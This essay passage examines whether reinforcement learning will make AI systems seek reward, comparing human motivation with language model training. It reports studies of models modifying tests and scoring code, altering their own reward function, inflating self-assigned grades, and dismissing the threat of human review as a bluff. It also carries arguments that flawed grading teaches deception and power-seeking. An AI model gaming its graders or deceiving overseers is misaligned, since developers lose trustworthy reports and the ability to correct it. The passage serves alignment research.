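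People look most like kludges, with separate desires for food, sex, company and many other things that together served fitness well enough in the past. Mallen gives a reason why AI training may be less likely to end with a kludge. Each time an AI meets a new kind of task, it may lack a suitable habit but still be able to work out what would score well. Training would then strengthen the general motive that made it act on this knowledge. Early humans could not have worked out what would raise their inclusive fitness, so evolution could not replace their many narrow desires with one general one in this way. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a handful of narrow motives may also be enough for an AI to score well.

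The model makes the disagreement between Turner and his critics easier to test because it specifies conditions that would make reward-seeking more likely: varied tasks, graders with flaws that an AI can predict, and training that continues long enough to matter. It doesn't estimate how strong each effect is. Like Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, it concerns only behavior, and it treats an AI as having a motive whenever doing so helps predict what the AI will do.

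In a later clarification, Mallen used human desires to explain why an AI's motives matter even when different motives produce the same behavior in training. People differ in how much they want status, new experiences, casual sex or children. Selection favored each of these desires in at least some people, but in the modern world they lead to very different lives. One person collects followers online, another becomes a researcher, and another plans a large family. Two AIs with different motives could likewise behave identically during training, then differently once they have new options.

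Mallen also stressed that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than genetic selection, and expects the same of AIs once they can remember more and communicate better. AIs might also change their motives by thinking about them. The original model mostly leaves this out, but Mallen now thinks it could be the most important influence. Culture and reflection make the human example harder to interpret. A couple who stop at two children may be following their neighbors' customs as much as any inherited desire, so we can't infer from their choice how close genetic selection alone would have come to making them want fitness.

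## Is the brain the same kind of learner as a trained network?

Paul Christiano, who thinks people want something close to fitness, also questioned whether people are a good guide to reinforcement learning. He accepted that reward shapes people to some extent, as premise A1 requires, but thought many other processes in the brain have a massive effect on what people pursue. If he is right, people may be indifferent to reward because of those other processes, and a network that learned only from reward might not share their indifference.

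The fear of death and parents' desire for their children to succeed didn't seem to Christiano to fit a theory in which people learn everything they want from reward. The fear of death is hard for such a theory to explain because nobody can learn from having died. People can learn from pain and narrow escapes, and anyone who hopes to see their children grow up has a reason to stay alive, but neither fact easily explains why a high ledge frightens people who have never fallen.

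Byrnes replied that the brain is roughly like the code for a reinforcement learning agent that plans. That code might include one part that learns to predict the world, another that learns values, a third that calculates the reward, and a lot of routine code for setting up the network and moving data around. Programmers would still call the program a reinforcement learning agent, even though it does much besides learn from reward. The brain also has circuits that learn nothing, such as the one that regulates heart rate. Genes must specify that circuit, because a baby who had to learn to regulate its heart rate would die. Turner added that complicated behavior doesn't require a complicated learning rule. The language model GPT-3, for example, is far more complex than the procedure that trained it.

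These replies show that people can be reinforcement learners despite everything else in their brains, but not that reinforcement learning makes people indifferent to reward. The argument against reward-seeking AI depends on that second point. Byrnes said he would have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try." The weaker claim is much easier to support with a human example.

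### Shard theory

Pope and Turner gave a more ambitious answer in 2022 with shard theory, which holds that adult values grow out of simple rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke. After many such moments, the person has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. On this theory, genes supply only crude reward circuits, and most of the brain's other circuits start close to random. *Shard Theory*, an overview by a supporter, treats the neocortex as the trained network and the regions beneath it as the source of its reward.

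If shard theory is right, love for a child develops much as friendship does, and Christiano's first example is no longer a problem. One objection is that twin studies and genetic data link some differences in people's biases to their genes. A defender of the theory replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution almost certainly didn't encode mathematics in the genome. Genes might instead affect how quickly a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. This reply is reasonable, but if it is correct, Christiano is still partly right, because genes would shape people's values in ways other than through reward.

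### Two learners, step by step

Whatever the right theory of the brain, it differs from a language model in how it learns from reward.

| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Dozens of innate drives | Usually one score from a grader |
| When it learns | Continually, throughout life | After complete answers, and usually not after release |
| What reward changes | Estimates of how good things are, which guide choices | The probability of each word |
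| Planning | Imagining outcomes before choosing | Reasoning in text, or a search that engineers add |
| Starting point | A newborn's brain, with little knowledge | A network that can already predict human writing |

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that people have dozens of innate drives. Many of them fade once satisfied, so after a large meal food stops being rewarding and people can turn to company or sleep. A grader's score doesn't normally lose its value like this. High-scoring answers to coding, math and medical questions may also have little in common except the score. People may want many different things partly because many different things reward them, so they are weak evidence that a network trained on a single score would develop a similar variety of wants. This weakens the argument from human motivation against reward-seeking AI.

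Byrnes defines a desire as an idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Because the brain learns continually, he thinks a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Suppose the boy who came to love his grandfather by listening to his stories gets no reward from visiting him in the hospital. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value he places on visiting would fall from 1 to 0.35 after ten visits and almost to zero after fifty. If he still cares, then on Byrnes's account some other reward must be sustaining his concern. Byrnes suggests Sympathy Reward, an innate reward for believing that a friend is happy and a punishment for believing that the friend is suffering.

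This is less reassuring about AI than the idea that early rewards simply create lasting concerns. A network has no innate sympathy to sustain its concern for people if training stops rewarding that concern. However, the simplest policy gradient rule doesn't change a habit that goes unrewarded, while versions that subtract the expected reward weaken it.

Training also usually stops when a company releases a model, which weakens the argument for reward-seeking AI. That argument uses evidence from drugs and electrodes, which change a person's brain with every use. A model with fixed parameters might discover a way to raise its score after release, but the discovery wouldn't make it permanently more likely to do so again. This protection is incomplete because a model can still learn from the text it is given, and developers may train it further on its experiences.

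### People plan

Turner later clarified that the 2022 essay was about policy gradient methods that don't give the agent a model of the world to plan with. One critic with a background in neuroscience pointed out that people plan, at least when a decision is important, so they aren't the kind of learner Turner meant. The critic also thought a better planner would pursue reward more consistently.

This is a fair criticism of using people to illustrate how policy gradients work. But the human evidence may support a different and stronger claim, that even an agent capable of planning for reward might not do so. Many people understand what Nozick's machine offers and still refuse it. Another commenter replied to the critic that many highly rational people would also refuse reward when it conflicts with what they value most. The commenter added that someone who planned to maximize their lifetime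 pleasure would have to spend years working for a distant future self. Anyone able to do that can care about something other than how they feel now, and could use the same ability to serve a cause instead.

Engineers can also add planning to a network that has none. They might have a language model write a hundred answers, then use the one that a grading model scores highest. The combined system searches for reward even if the language model alone doesn't. People have no close equivalent, so human behavior is weak evidence about such systems.

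### What the learner already knows

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models at that time got most of their abilities from pretraining, and that training on human ratings made them more polite but somewhat less competent. If developers pushed such training too far, a model might write "bean bean bean" because the grader happened to score it well, so they limit how much the training can change the network.

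That limit weakens the argument for reward-seeking AI because it keeps the model close to the ordinary human behavior it learned to imitate, whereas Olds's rats had no such limit. But Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to fade as companies do more reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and notes that models trained this way had already lied and cheated.

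People may have something like pretraining too. One commenter on shard theory argued that most human values come from culture, which people absorb largely through language, much as a language model learns to predict text. A child hears that stealing is wrong long before having a real chance to steal. If the commenter is right, people and language models are more alike than the table suggests. But then culture may explain much of people's restraint, rather than the way reward strengthens thoughts, and premise A3 loses some of its support.

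### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes considers another difference more important than any of these. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, including graders that score a model's answer. A rare exception is a curiosity reward, which depends on what the agent finds surprising.

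Byrnes thinks many human rewards depend on what a person is thinking. If you close your eyes after seeing a big spider, you stay frightened because you still believe the spider is there. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain learns which thoughts go with spiders, and these thoughts can then trigger punishment even when no spider is in view. If the brain punished you only while you could see the spider, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would learn to do it whenever you saw one.

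People may refrain from tampering with their own rewards partly because those rewards depend on what they believe. A robot that loses reward whenever its camera sees trash lacks this protection, and could avoid the loss by covering the camera. Most graders have no access to what a model believes, which weakens the argument that AI won't seek reward because people don't.

People can tamper with their rewards in another way, though, because they have some control over what they think about. If thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant, they can get relief by thinking about something else. They can also persuade themselves that the friend is fine, or that someone in trouble is an enemy who deserves it. Byrnes thinks all of this happens, and finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. These everyday cases support premise F2 because people make themselves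 feel better without fixing what is wrong.

Byrnes also argues that rewards based only on behavior will eventually teach AIs to deceive. A grader can punish only the lies it detects, so it treats honesty and undetected lying alike. He compares an AI in training to a prisoner who is caught and harshly punished each time he tries to escape. Later there is a riot, the guards are dead, the door is open, and a bus is waiting to take prisoners to a country that won't send them back. We would expect him to leave, because the punishments taught him when escape would fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

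The comparison is a convincing illustration of how punishment can leave a desire in place, but the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and an AI might not start out wanting to deceive. An AI might also deceive its developers for reasons other than reward, such as wanting more computers so it can write a great scientific paper. Byrnes expects such an AI to care about impressing its graders rather than about the quality of the paper, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

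### Approval Reward

Byrnes's main example of a reward that depends on thoughts is Approval Reward, as he called it in late 2025. It is an innate reward for believing that friends and people you admire think well of you, and a punishment for believing that they think badly of you. Imagining their reaction can also trigger it. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, and get a little reward from doing so.

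*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his 2024 account of the brain circuit that might produce it, starts with parts of the brainstem that detect faces, voices and eye contact. When they detect someone, the brain briefly disconnects its model of feelings from the sensations of its own body. Any feeling it represents at that moment is therefore its guess about the other person's. A predictor that has learned to recognize your own pleasure now responds to theirs. Roughly, the reward is then:

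reward = friend or enemy (+ or −) × importance of the person × how pleased they seem

The same circuit would produce both sympathy and a desire for approval. When someone looks you in the eye, they are usually thinking about you, so if they are pleased, it is often with you. If the person is an enemy, their displeasure becomes rewarding instead.

Approval Reward could explain how people work towards distant goals. Someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures for months, but can feel proud of the plan from the first day. Approval Reward could also explain why people follow rules when nobody is watching, since they can still imagine what their friends would think. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following a rule. He expects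 the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, but not to take pride in following them.

The evidence for the circuit is thin. Nearly all animals have innate reactions to their own species, and in experiments, rats will choose a maze path that benefits another rat, or free a trapped rat they are friendly with. But Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit, because rats might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. Nobody has located the neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best," and his ideas are still changing. In June 2026 he advised people not to bother with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier essay on why people like and admire one another, because so little of it had held up.

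One commenter also found a gap in the explanation of why people punish rule-breakers. If nobody had ever seen such a punishment, nobody would expect to win approval by punishing someone. Byrnes answered that the first punishments could have come from ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters fighting over whether the family should eat pizza or sushi. Onlookers would learn that people get angry at what they dislike, and could then show their loyalties by getting angry too. The answer is plausible, but Byrnes worked it out only after the objection, and it hasn't been tested independently.

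A more general version of the idea is easier to accept. Most people care what others think of them, and no standard way of training AI reproduces that concern directly. If this concern is a large part of why people don't pursue reward ruthlessly, then premise A4, that AI systems resemble people in the respects that matter, is doubtful. Language models are a partial exception because they can learn approval-seeking behavior by imitating people. Byrnes takes no position on whether this behavior would persist in more powerful models.

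Byrnes is also unsure whether Approval Reward would work in an AI even if developers managed to build it in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he presents an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist suspects that people stay honest partly because they might get caught, so an AI powerful enough never to get caught would have nothing to restrain it. The optimist replies that people also try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and they can't brainwash either one into approving. Byrnes says he has gone back and forth on the question for a long time.

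A reader of Byrnes described an experience that supports the pessimist's view. The reader had been extremely selfless, then deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character. Afterwards, they felt proud of doing things that benefited themselves. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a person can tamper with Approval Reward by changing the imagined audience, without drugs or electrodes.

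### A planner inside the network

The objections so far concern whether people resemble networks, but one of Turner's critics objected to inferring what a trained network does from how its training method works. A network trained with a policy gradient method may have goals and make plans, even though the method itself doesn't.

The critic's example was the network from the start of this subject that sees its past rewards and learns to switch levers. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the odds of the levers having just swapped are 1 to 500. After a swap, pulling the formerly good lever fails four times as often as before. Each failure in a row therefore multiplies the odds of a swap by four:

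odds of a swap = (1/500) × 4^(number of failures)

After four failures, the odds that the levers have swapped are 256 to 500, so it is better to stay with the same lever. After five, they are 1,024 to 500, so it is better to change. A network trained through many swaps can behave as if it were doing this calculation, even after its parameters are frozen. If designers also told it which lever was currently better, it could learn to change levers without failing first.

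The example shows that a simple training method can produce a network that adjusts its behavior to get reward, so it refutes any argument that networks can't seek reward because policy gradients only reinforce past actions. But it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the lever game, pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. To test for that, designers would have to add something like a button that changes the displayed reward without giving any, and see whether the network preferred it.

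The critic's other example was evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan to win at Go. Pope objects that evolution only sets up the learning process. This counts against the evolution example but not against the lever network, which ordinary training can produce.

Training can also turn planning into habit. Planning takes a lot of computation, so training may replace it with a habit that needs less, once that habit works well enough. In the lever task, a network could keep pulling the same lever until its recent rewards fell below a certain level. People do something similar when they stop thinking about a familiar route to work. A network that starts out planning for reward could therefore end up with habits that no longer depend on predicting reward, especially if its tasks vary little. More varied tasks would favor planning, but planning to do the task would work just as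 well as planning for reward wherever the grader scored the task correctly.

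## Can a model know and control its reward in ways a person cannot?

The network that learned to switch levers received its past rewards as input, which most networks don't. How a learner comes to treat its reward may depend on its access to that reward. Access can mean having the concept of reward, perceiving the signal, predicting it, or being able to alter it.

| | A person | A language model in training | A language model after release |
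|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | Years after forming attachments, if ever | Yes, from pretraining | Yes |
| Perceives the signal | Feels pleasure, which may not be the signal | Usually not | Usually there is no signal |
| Can predict it | Roughly, from experience | Often, by working out what the grader wants | Only what a grader would have given |
| Can alter it | Crudely, with drugs or electrodes | If developers leave it within reach | Usually there is nothing to alter |

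A language model therefore knows more about its reward than most people know about theirs, but has less direct contact with it.

### Knowing what reward is

People love their parents and friends years before they hear of dopamine. In 2022 Turner expected AI systems, too, to form other goals before they learned what reward was. He argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, before other goals did. But he thought a system wouldn't know what reward was that early, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen.

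Turner withdrew this argument in 2025 because language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He said that in 2022 he had mostly been picturing a robot with a reward button and hadn't understood how much language models know by that stage.

He gave two more reasons for thinking reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. A model trained on text in which clever AIs chase reward may come to treat itself as a clever AI and chase reward too. Language models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward-seeker could probably get one by asking. The last reason provides little evidence about whether reward-seeking will arise by accident.

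The withdrawal means accepting part of premise F3, because a language model lacks the protection people get from first learning what they love. Still, understanding a reward doesn't make anyone want it, as Byrnes's refusal to smoke shows.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system preferring reward to the task often enough to pass his 70% threshold. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach reward-seeking. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns it. This requirement makes the prediction hard to refute, because a model that wanted only reward but earned it by honestly pleasing its grader wouldn't count.

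Turner also predicted that such behavior would come from training text about misbehaving AIs. This prediction would fail only if the behavior also appeared in a model that had never seen text about AI, persisted after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs were removed, or clearly came from reinforcement learning alone. It matters more for the comparison with people. If a model seeks reward only because it imitates the AIs in its training text, then human motivation is weak evidence about it either way.

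A model that understands reward may also recognize attempts to find out whether it wants reward, a problem Olds did not have with his rats. Højmark and colleagues published a transcript in which a model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another transcript, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. This is one reason the team changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

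### A signal the model never sees

Someone who bites into pizza feels pleasure within seconds, but a policy network usually doesn't receive its reward as input. It starts its next answer with no record of how the last one scored.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2022 that this would make reward a hard goal to learn. He compared it to the difference between caring about children, whom people can see, and caring about genes, which they can't. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that when a model chooses an action, the reward for that action doesn't exist yet. A gold coin or a finish line is already in view, so credit assignment can easily reinforce wanting it. Once a model wants coins, it has no reason to switch to another goal just because that goal tracks reward more closely.

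Christiano replied that genes are a poor comparison because models will understand reward during training. He added that people want some things they will never observe, such as a legacy after their death. The example is a good answer to the view that a learner can want only what it perceives, but it doesn't show that such wants form as easily as a wish for children or coins.

Some models also see something close to their reward. A coding model that runs tests while it works can see whether they pass, which in training is often a good predictor of its score.

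A released model usually receives no reward, so one that still wanted reward would have to want something hypothetical, such as the score its answer would get if developers used the conversation for training. Christiano thought a model could easily learn this idea, since companies train on samples of what released models write. But Højmark and colleagues warn that when no grader is present, nothing makes a reward-seeker behave as its developers intended.

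Released models rarely write about grading or oversight outside the scenario they are in. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for such reasoning, which they call "metagaming". Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Such searches may miss a model that takes a grader into account without writing about it.

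### Predicting the score

A model that is never shown its reward may still be able to predict it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from another model's internal activity, whether that model would solve a problem. The network needed less than 1% of the model's neurons, even before the model had written a word, though these early predictions were only moderately accurate. They called these neurons "value neurons", after the brain cells that represent how valuable something is.

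To see whether the neurons mattered, the team switched off the top 1% of them in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons instead left accuracy at about 75% on average. The team tested factual questions in only one layer, and switching off the top neurons there hardly changed performance on them.

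The team also looked for something like the dopamine signal. They had the model finish its solution many times from the start of a paragraph and again from the end. If 2 in 10 attempts succeeded from the start and 7 in 10 from the end, the paragraph had raised the chance of success by 0.5, which is its temporal-difference error when γ is 1. The activity of a small group of neurons tracked this error, peaking when the model found a key step and dipping when it made a mistake.

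The resemblance to Schultz's monkeys is striking but limited. Most neuroscientists think dopamine changes the brain's connections, whereas these neurons were active in a model whose parameters stayed fixed. The reward in this study was a correct answer, so the neurons may track whether the answer is likely to be right, much as a mathematician can sense that a proof is going well without caring about a prize. Xu and colleagues call their evidence from switching off neurons preliminary, since the neurons they chose might matter for other reasons.

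Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) gives more direct evidence that models represent their graders. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In coding tasks where Claude had a good chance of exploiting another model's grading, the descriptions often mentioned a grader even though Claude had written nothing about one. Usually they seemed to reflect a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but sometimes Claude appeared to be considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

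The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, so Anthropic checked it against a separate measure, and the results broadly agreed. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders reward. They saw no serious increase in misbehavior. The researchers tested a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and the representation was less active in deployment than in the relevant training tasks. A model's representation of its grader can therefore affect its behavior, but in this case the effects were mostly superficial.

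A model that correctly predicts its grader's score has predicted the number that will be used to train it. A pupil who knows a teacher's tastes can also predict a grade, but can't work out their brain's training signal by studying the teacher.

### Altering the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, tested whether a language model would alter its own reward. The researchers trained Claude on tasks that gradually nudged it toward changing its reward function, then gave it the chance. According to Turner, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was obviously broken. He takes this as evidence for his prediction that trained systems won't primarily pursue the reward signal.

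The rate was about 1 in 4,000, which is very low for a model that had been nudged in that direction. But if a training run gave the model the same opportunity a million times, it would produce about 240 cases at this rate, and the algorithm could reinforce each one that raised the reward. The result is also two years old, and later models are much more capable.

By 2025, newer models were interfering with how their work was scored. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models tried to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models long tasks that offered shortcuts, some of which involved tampering with the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model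 trained with more reinforcement learning. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions.

Thaman's percentages aren't comparable with the 8 in 33,000 because they include milder shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Altering a test is closer to reward-seeking than memorizing its answers, because the model is no longer trying to pass the test as written. But the model may still be trying only to finish its assigned task, and treating the test as an obstacle. In 72% of the cases Thaman recorded, the model wrote out a justification, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

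*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two small models. The models did a task, such as summarizing a news story, then graded their own work from 0 to 1. For one group, that grade was the reward, which gave the models complete control of the signal. Another group also graded itself, but its reward depended only on how good the work was.

When the grade was the reward, the models graded their summaries about 0.92 higher than the summaries deserved. When it was not, the gap was about 0.55, so the models were already overconfident and controlling the reward made them much more so. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, ended up with a reward of about 0.95 for summaries that deserved 0.05. The other, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

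Africa and Ting also proved that inflating the grade is the best policy whenever honest work can't earn full marks. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.8, an inflated grade earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Inflating every time is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while one honest grade followed by inflation is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The proof doesn't show that training will find this policy. It was easy to find here because a high grade is just a number the model might write anyway, whereas value iteration's path to the cocaine took 100 days.

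People can't control their reward this way, since calling a dull meal delicious doesn't train the brain to like it. But the result doesn't show that the models wanted reward, or even knew that the grade was their reward, because the algorithm would have made high grades more likely either way. Researchers could learn more by telling the trained models that their grades no longer count and checking whether the grades fall.

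None of these later results meets all of Turner's conditions. Thaman's shortcut rates are far below 70%, METR's examples could come from models that want to complete their tasks, and Africa and Ting didn't make their models choose between the reward and the task.

### What would it mean to want the signal itself?

One reply to Turner's 2022 essay argues that no policy can care about reward as such. The computer that trains an AI is part of the same world as the AI, so the reward is a physical thing, such as a number stored in memory. A policy that appears to want reward must want some particular fact about the world to be true, such as the stored number being high, the reward function giving a high output, or the training algorithm keeping the policy in place. One of these can be true without the others. If someone disconnected the stored number from the training algorithm, a policy could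 still care about the number even though it no longer affected training. Even so, the reply holds that wireheading is likely in some circumstances, since a policy that cares about the stored number could score very well.

The argument is right that a wish for reward must be a wish about the world, but so must a wish for money. A bank balance is a number in a computer, yet most people who want money want whatever will buy things, and would switch currencies if theirs collapsed. A policy could similarly want whatever number is currently training it to be high, which is what most people would mean by wanting reward. So the argument shows that the phrase "wanting reward" is ambiguous, rather than that a policy cannot want reward.

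Ngo asked which concept of reward a model would learn. He listed several that would fit the same training but lead to different goals.

| What the model might care about | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The share of the possible reward that it gets | One perfect score |
| Avoiding low rewards on the computers used in training | Those computers no longer existing |
| Impressing the critic, a network that judges its actions | A critic that always gives high scores |
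| Its own reward in the current attempt | A high reward before the attempt ends |

Ngo didn't think any of these especially likely. He argued that a model that learns to get reward by doing tasks may not go on to seek it by taking over the training process. He found it plausible that a model would want reward for the current attempt, or as a means to some other goal, but doubted that it would want unlimited reward for its own sake. As further support, he noted that people care much more about pain and pleasure than about how their reward centers connect to the rest of the brain.

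Christiano answered that under each of these concepts, a capable enough model would seize power and then do something bad. He also argued, as Mallen later did, that flawed grading favors a model that cares about its evaluations over one that cares only about the task. That doesn't determine what form the model's concern for its evaluations would take.

They also disagreed about a model that knows its answers will be used for training only if it misbehaves badly. Ngo thought that a model seeking reward in training would misbehave just enough to have its answers used, which he found strange. Christiano replied that the misbehavior would score badly, so training would discourage it. He thought the model would learn to ignore whether an answer will be used and write one that would score well if it were used.

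Before its safety training, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and mixed up training with evaluation, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya. It also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. In one transcript it wrote that it cared only about its grade for that conversation, which fits the last row of the table. These examples suggest that o3 had a broad concept of being judged on the task in front of it, and there is little sign that it cared about a number inside the training algorithm. However, a model's own words are weak evidence of what it wants.

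*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about which number would be rewarded. Late in its reinforcement learning, the same model sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

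One commenter thought that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would follow the hint so openly, because a schemer would hide its motives. The researcher replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, and that it hadn't yet had any safety training that would give it a reason to look well behaved. They concluded that "we can't tell what it is." That seems right, because a model that wanted reward only as a means to something else could have behaved the same way.

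## Does training push harder on a network than life pushes on a person?

According to premise F3, most people don't seek reward partly because experience shapes their behavior only loosely. A bookkeeper whose pay has never depended on accuracy may still check every column after thirty years. If training shapes a network much more tightly, the network might come to seek reward where a person would not.

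How tightly training shapes a learner depends on how often it changes the learner, how many times the learner can try the same task, how much information each reward carries, how varied the tasks are, and whether anything stops the process. Training exceeds human life on some of these measures and falls well short on others.

### Updates, attempts and tasks

At Pope's rate of two updates a second, a brain would update itself about 5 billion times in a life of 80 years, or about 2.5 billion seconds. AI companies rarely publish comparable figures for their largest training runs, but three other projects give some idea of the range. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a network that learned a video game from scratch. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a language model chose its own rewards. *Avalon-M1*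 (2026) lists the tasks its developers used to train a model called Avalon-M1-Mini.

| | A person | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of experience | 2.5 billion seconds | 20 billion game steps (Cornelisse) |
| Updates | About 5 billion, at two a second | 600 (Zhong) |
| Attempts at exactly the same task | Usually one | 16 per prompt (Zhong) |
| Information per reward | Unknown | At most one bit from a right-or-wrong grade |
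| Variety | Everything the person does | 2.2 million tasks in 147 environments (*Avalon-M1*) |
| What stops the process | Death, though many drives fade once satisfied | Usually the end of training |

The game-playing network got about eight steps of experience for every second of a human life, but reached only 71% of the highest possible score. Its training method pools many steps before each update, so its 20 billion steps produced far fewer updates. Language models can learn from hundreds of updates because they start with so much knowledge. A brain almost certainly updates more often than either, but updates vary in size, so the count alone doesn't show which learner changes more.

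Repeated attempts give training a clearer advantage. Zhong's model answered each prompt 16 times from the same starting point, and the algorithm compared the answers. People can't do this, because someone who retakes an exam remembers the last one and has studied or worried in between. If one method succeeds 70% of the time and another 71%, it takes about 17,000 attempts at each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. People choose a career only a few times, but even Zhong's small run produced 38,400 answers. Training can therefore pick up small advantages that a person would never notice.

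Each grade in training carries little information. A right-or-wrong grade carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. People probably get rewards far more often than models get grades. Byrnes suspects that thoughts about other people's opinions alone bring small rewards thousands of times a day.

But a little information can have a large effect. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in a podcast that a single bit can teach efficiently because it isolates whether the answer was right. A model that learns by copying example answers has to match every word, including the words that don't matter. According to 张's Chinese news report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, another guest said that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters very little. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning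 Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the change is also very simple. Keeping only its largest pattern recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

Avalon-M1-Mini has enough tasks to give a person 75 new ones every day for 80 years. About 85% of them are in science and education, so the developers choose an environment first and then a task within it, which keeps the largest collections from crowding out the others. Human life is still more varied in kind, because none of the listed categories covers anything like raising a child or caring for a sick parent.

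### From one decision in a thousand to half

These measures matter for reward-seeking only if training favors it in the first place. Suppose a model aims its reasoning at reward in 0.1% of its decisions and at the task in the rest. Log-odds are a convenient way to follow what happens:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of decisions that aim at reward. A share of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9, and a share of 50% has log-odds of 0. If every update adds 0.01 to the log-odds, the share rises from 0.1% to 50% after about 690 updates.

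| Updates | Share of decisions aimed at reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 230 | 1% |
| 460 | 9% |
| 690 | 50% |
| 920 | 91% |
| 1,150 | 99% |

A researcher who read a few dozen of the model's answers from early in this run might find no sign of reward-seeking, although the pressure toward it was constant. Reward-seeking grows slowly at first because training can strengthen only behavior the model produces. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for language models, in which an answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the result "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

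The gain per update depends on how much more reward one kind of reasoning earns. *PRIOR* (2026) analyzes an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(hR), where R is the reward and h is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. For small steps, this gives:

gain in log-odds ≈ h × (average reward when aiming at reward − average reward when aiming at the task)

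With a step size of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 means that reasoning aimed at reward succeeds about 10 percentage points more often, for example 80% of the time instead of 70%.

| Advantage in success rate | Gain per update | Updates to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 690 |
| 1 point | 0.001 | 6,900 |
| 0.1 points | 0.0001 | 69,000 |
| None | 0 | Never |

Longer training can amplify smaller advantages, but it doesn't favor reasoning aimed at reward unless that reasoning earns more reward than reasoning aimed at the task.

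### How often does aiming at reward pay?

Christiano thinks a policy aimed at reward almost always has at least a slight advantage over one aimed at the task. For example, a human rater might mark answers down for including caveats, even necessary ones. A model that tries to inform the reader will keep the necessary caveats and earn slightly less reward than a model that tries to please the rater, which will drop them. Wherever the rater's judgment matches the task, the two models do equally well. Christiano therefore expects training to favor the policy aimed at reward over time, unless reward and task agree perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. He acknowledges that this isn't a theorem.

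Turner replied that Christiano had explained why training should favor such a policy but not how individual updates would build one. If an agent gets reward for leaving a maze, the updates strengthen whatever helped it tell exits from walls. This doesn't require the agent to represent the number that records its reward in the computer. The objection is now much weaker for language models, because pretraining gives them thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

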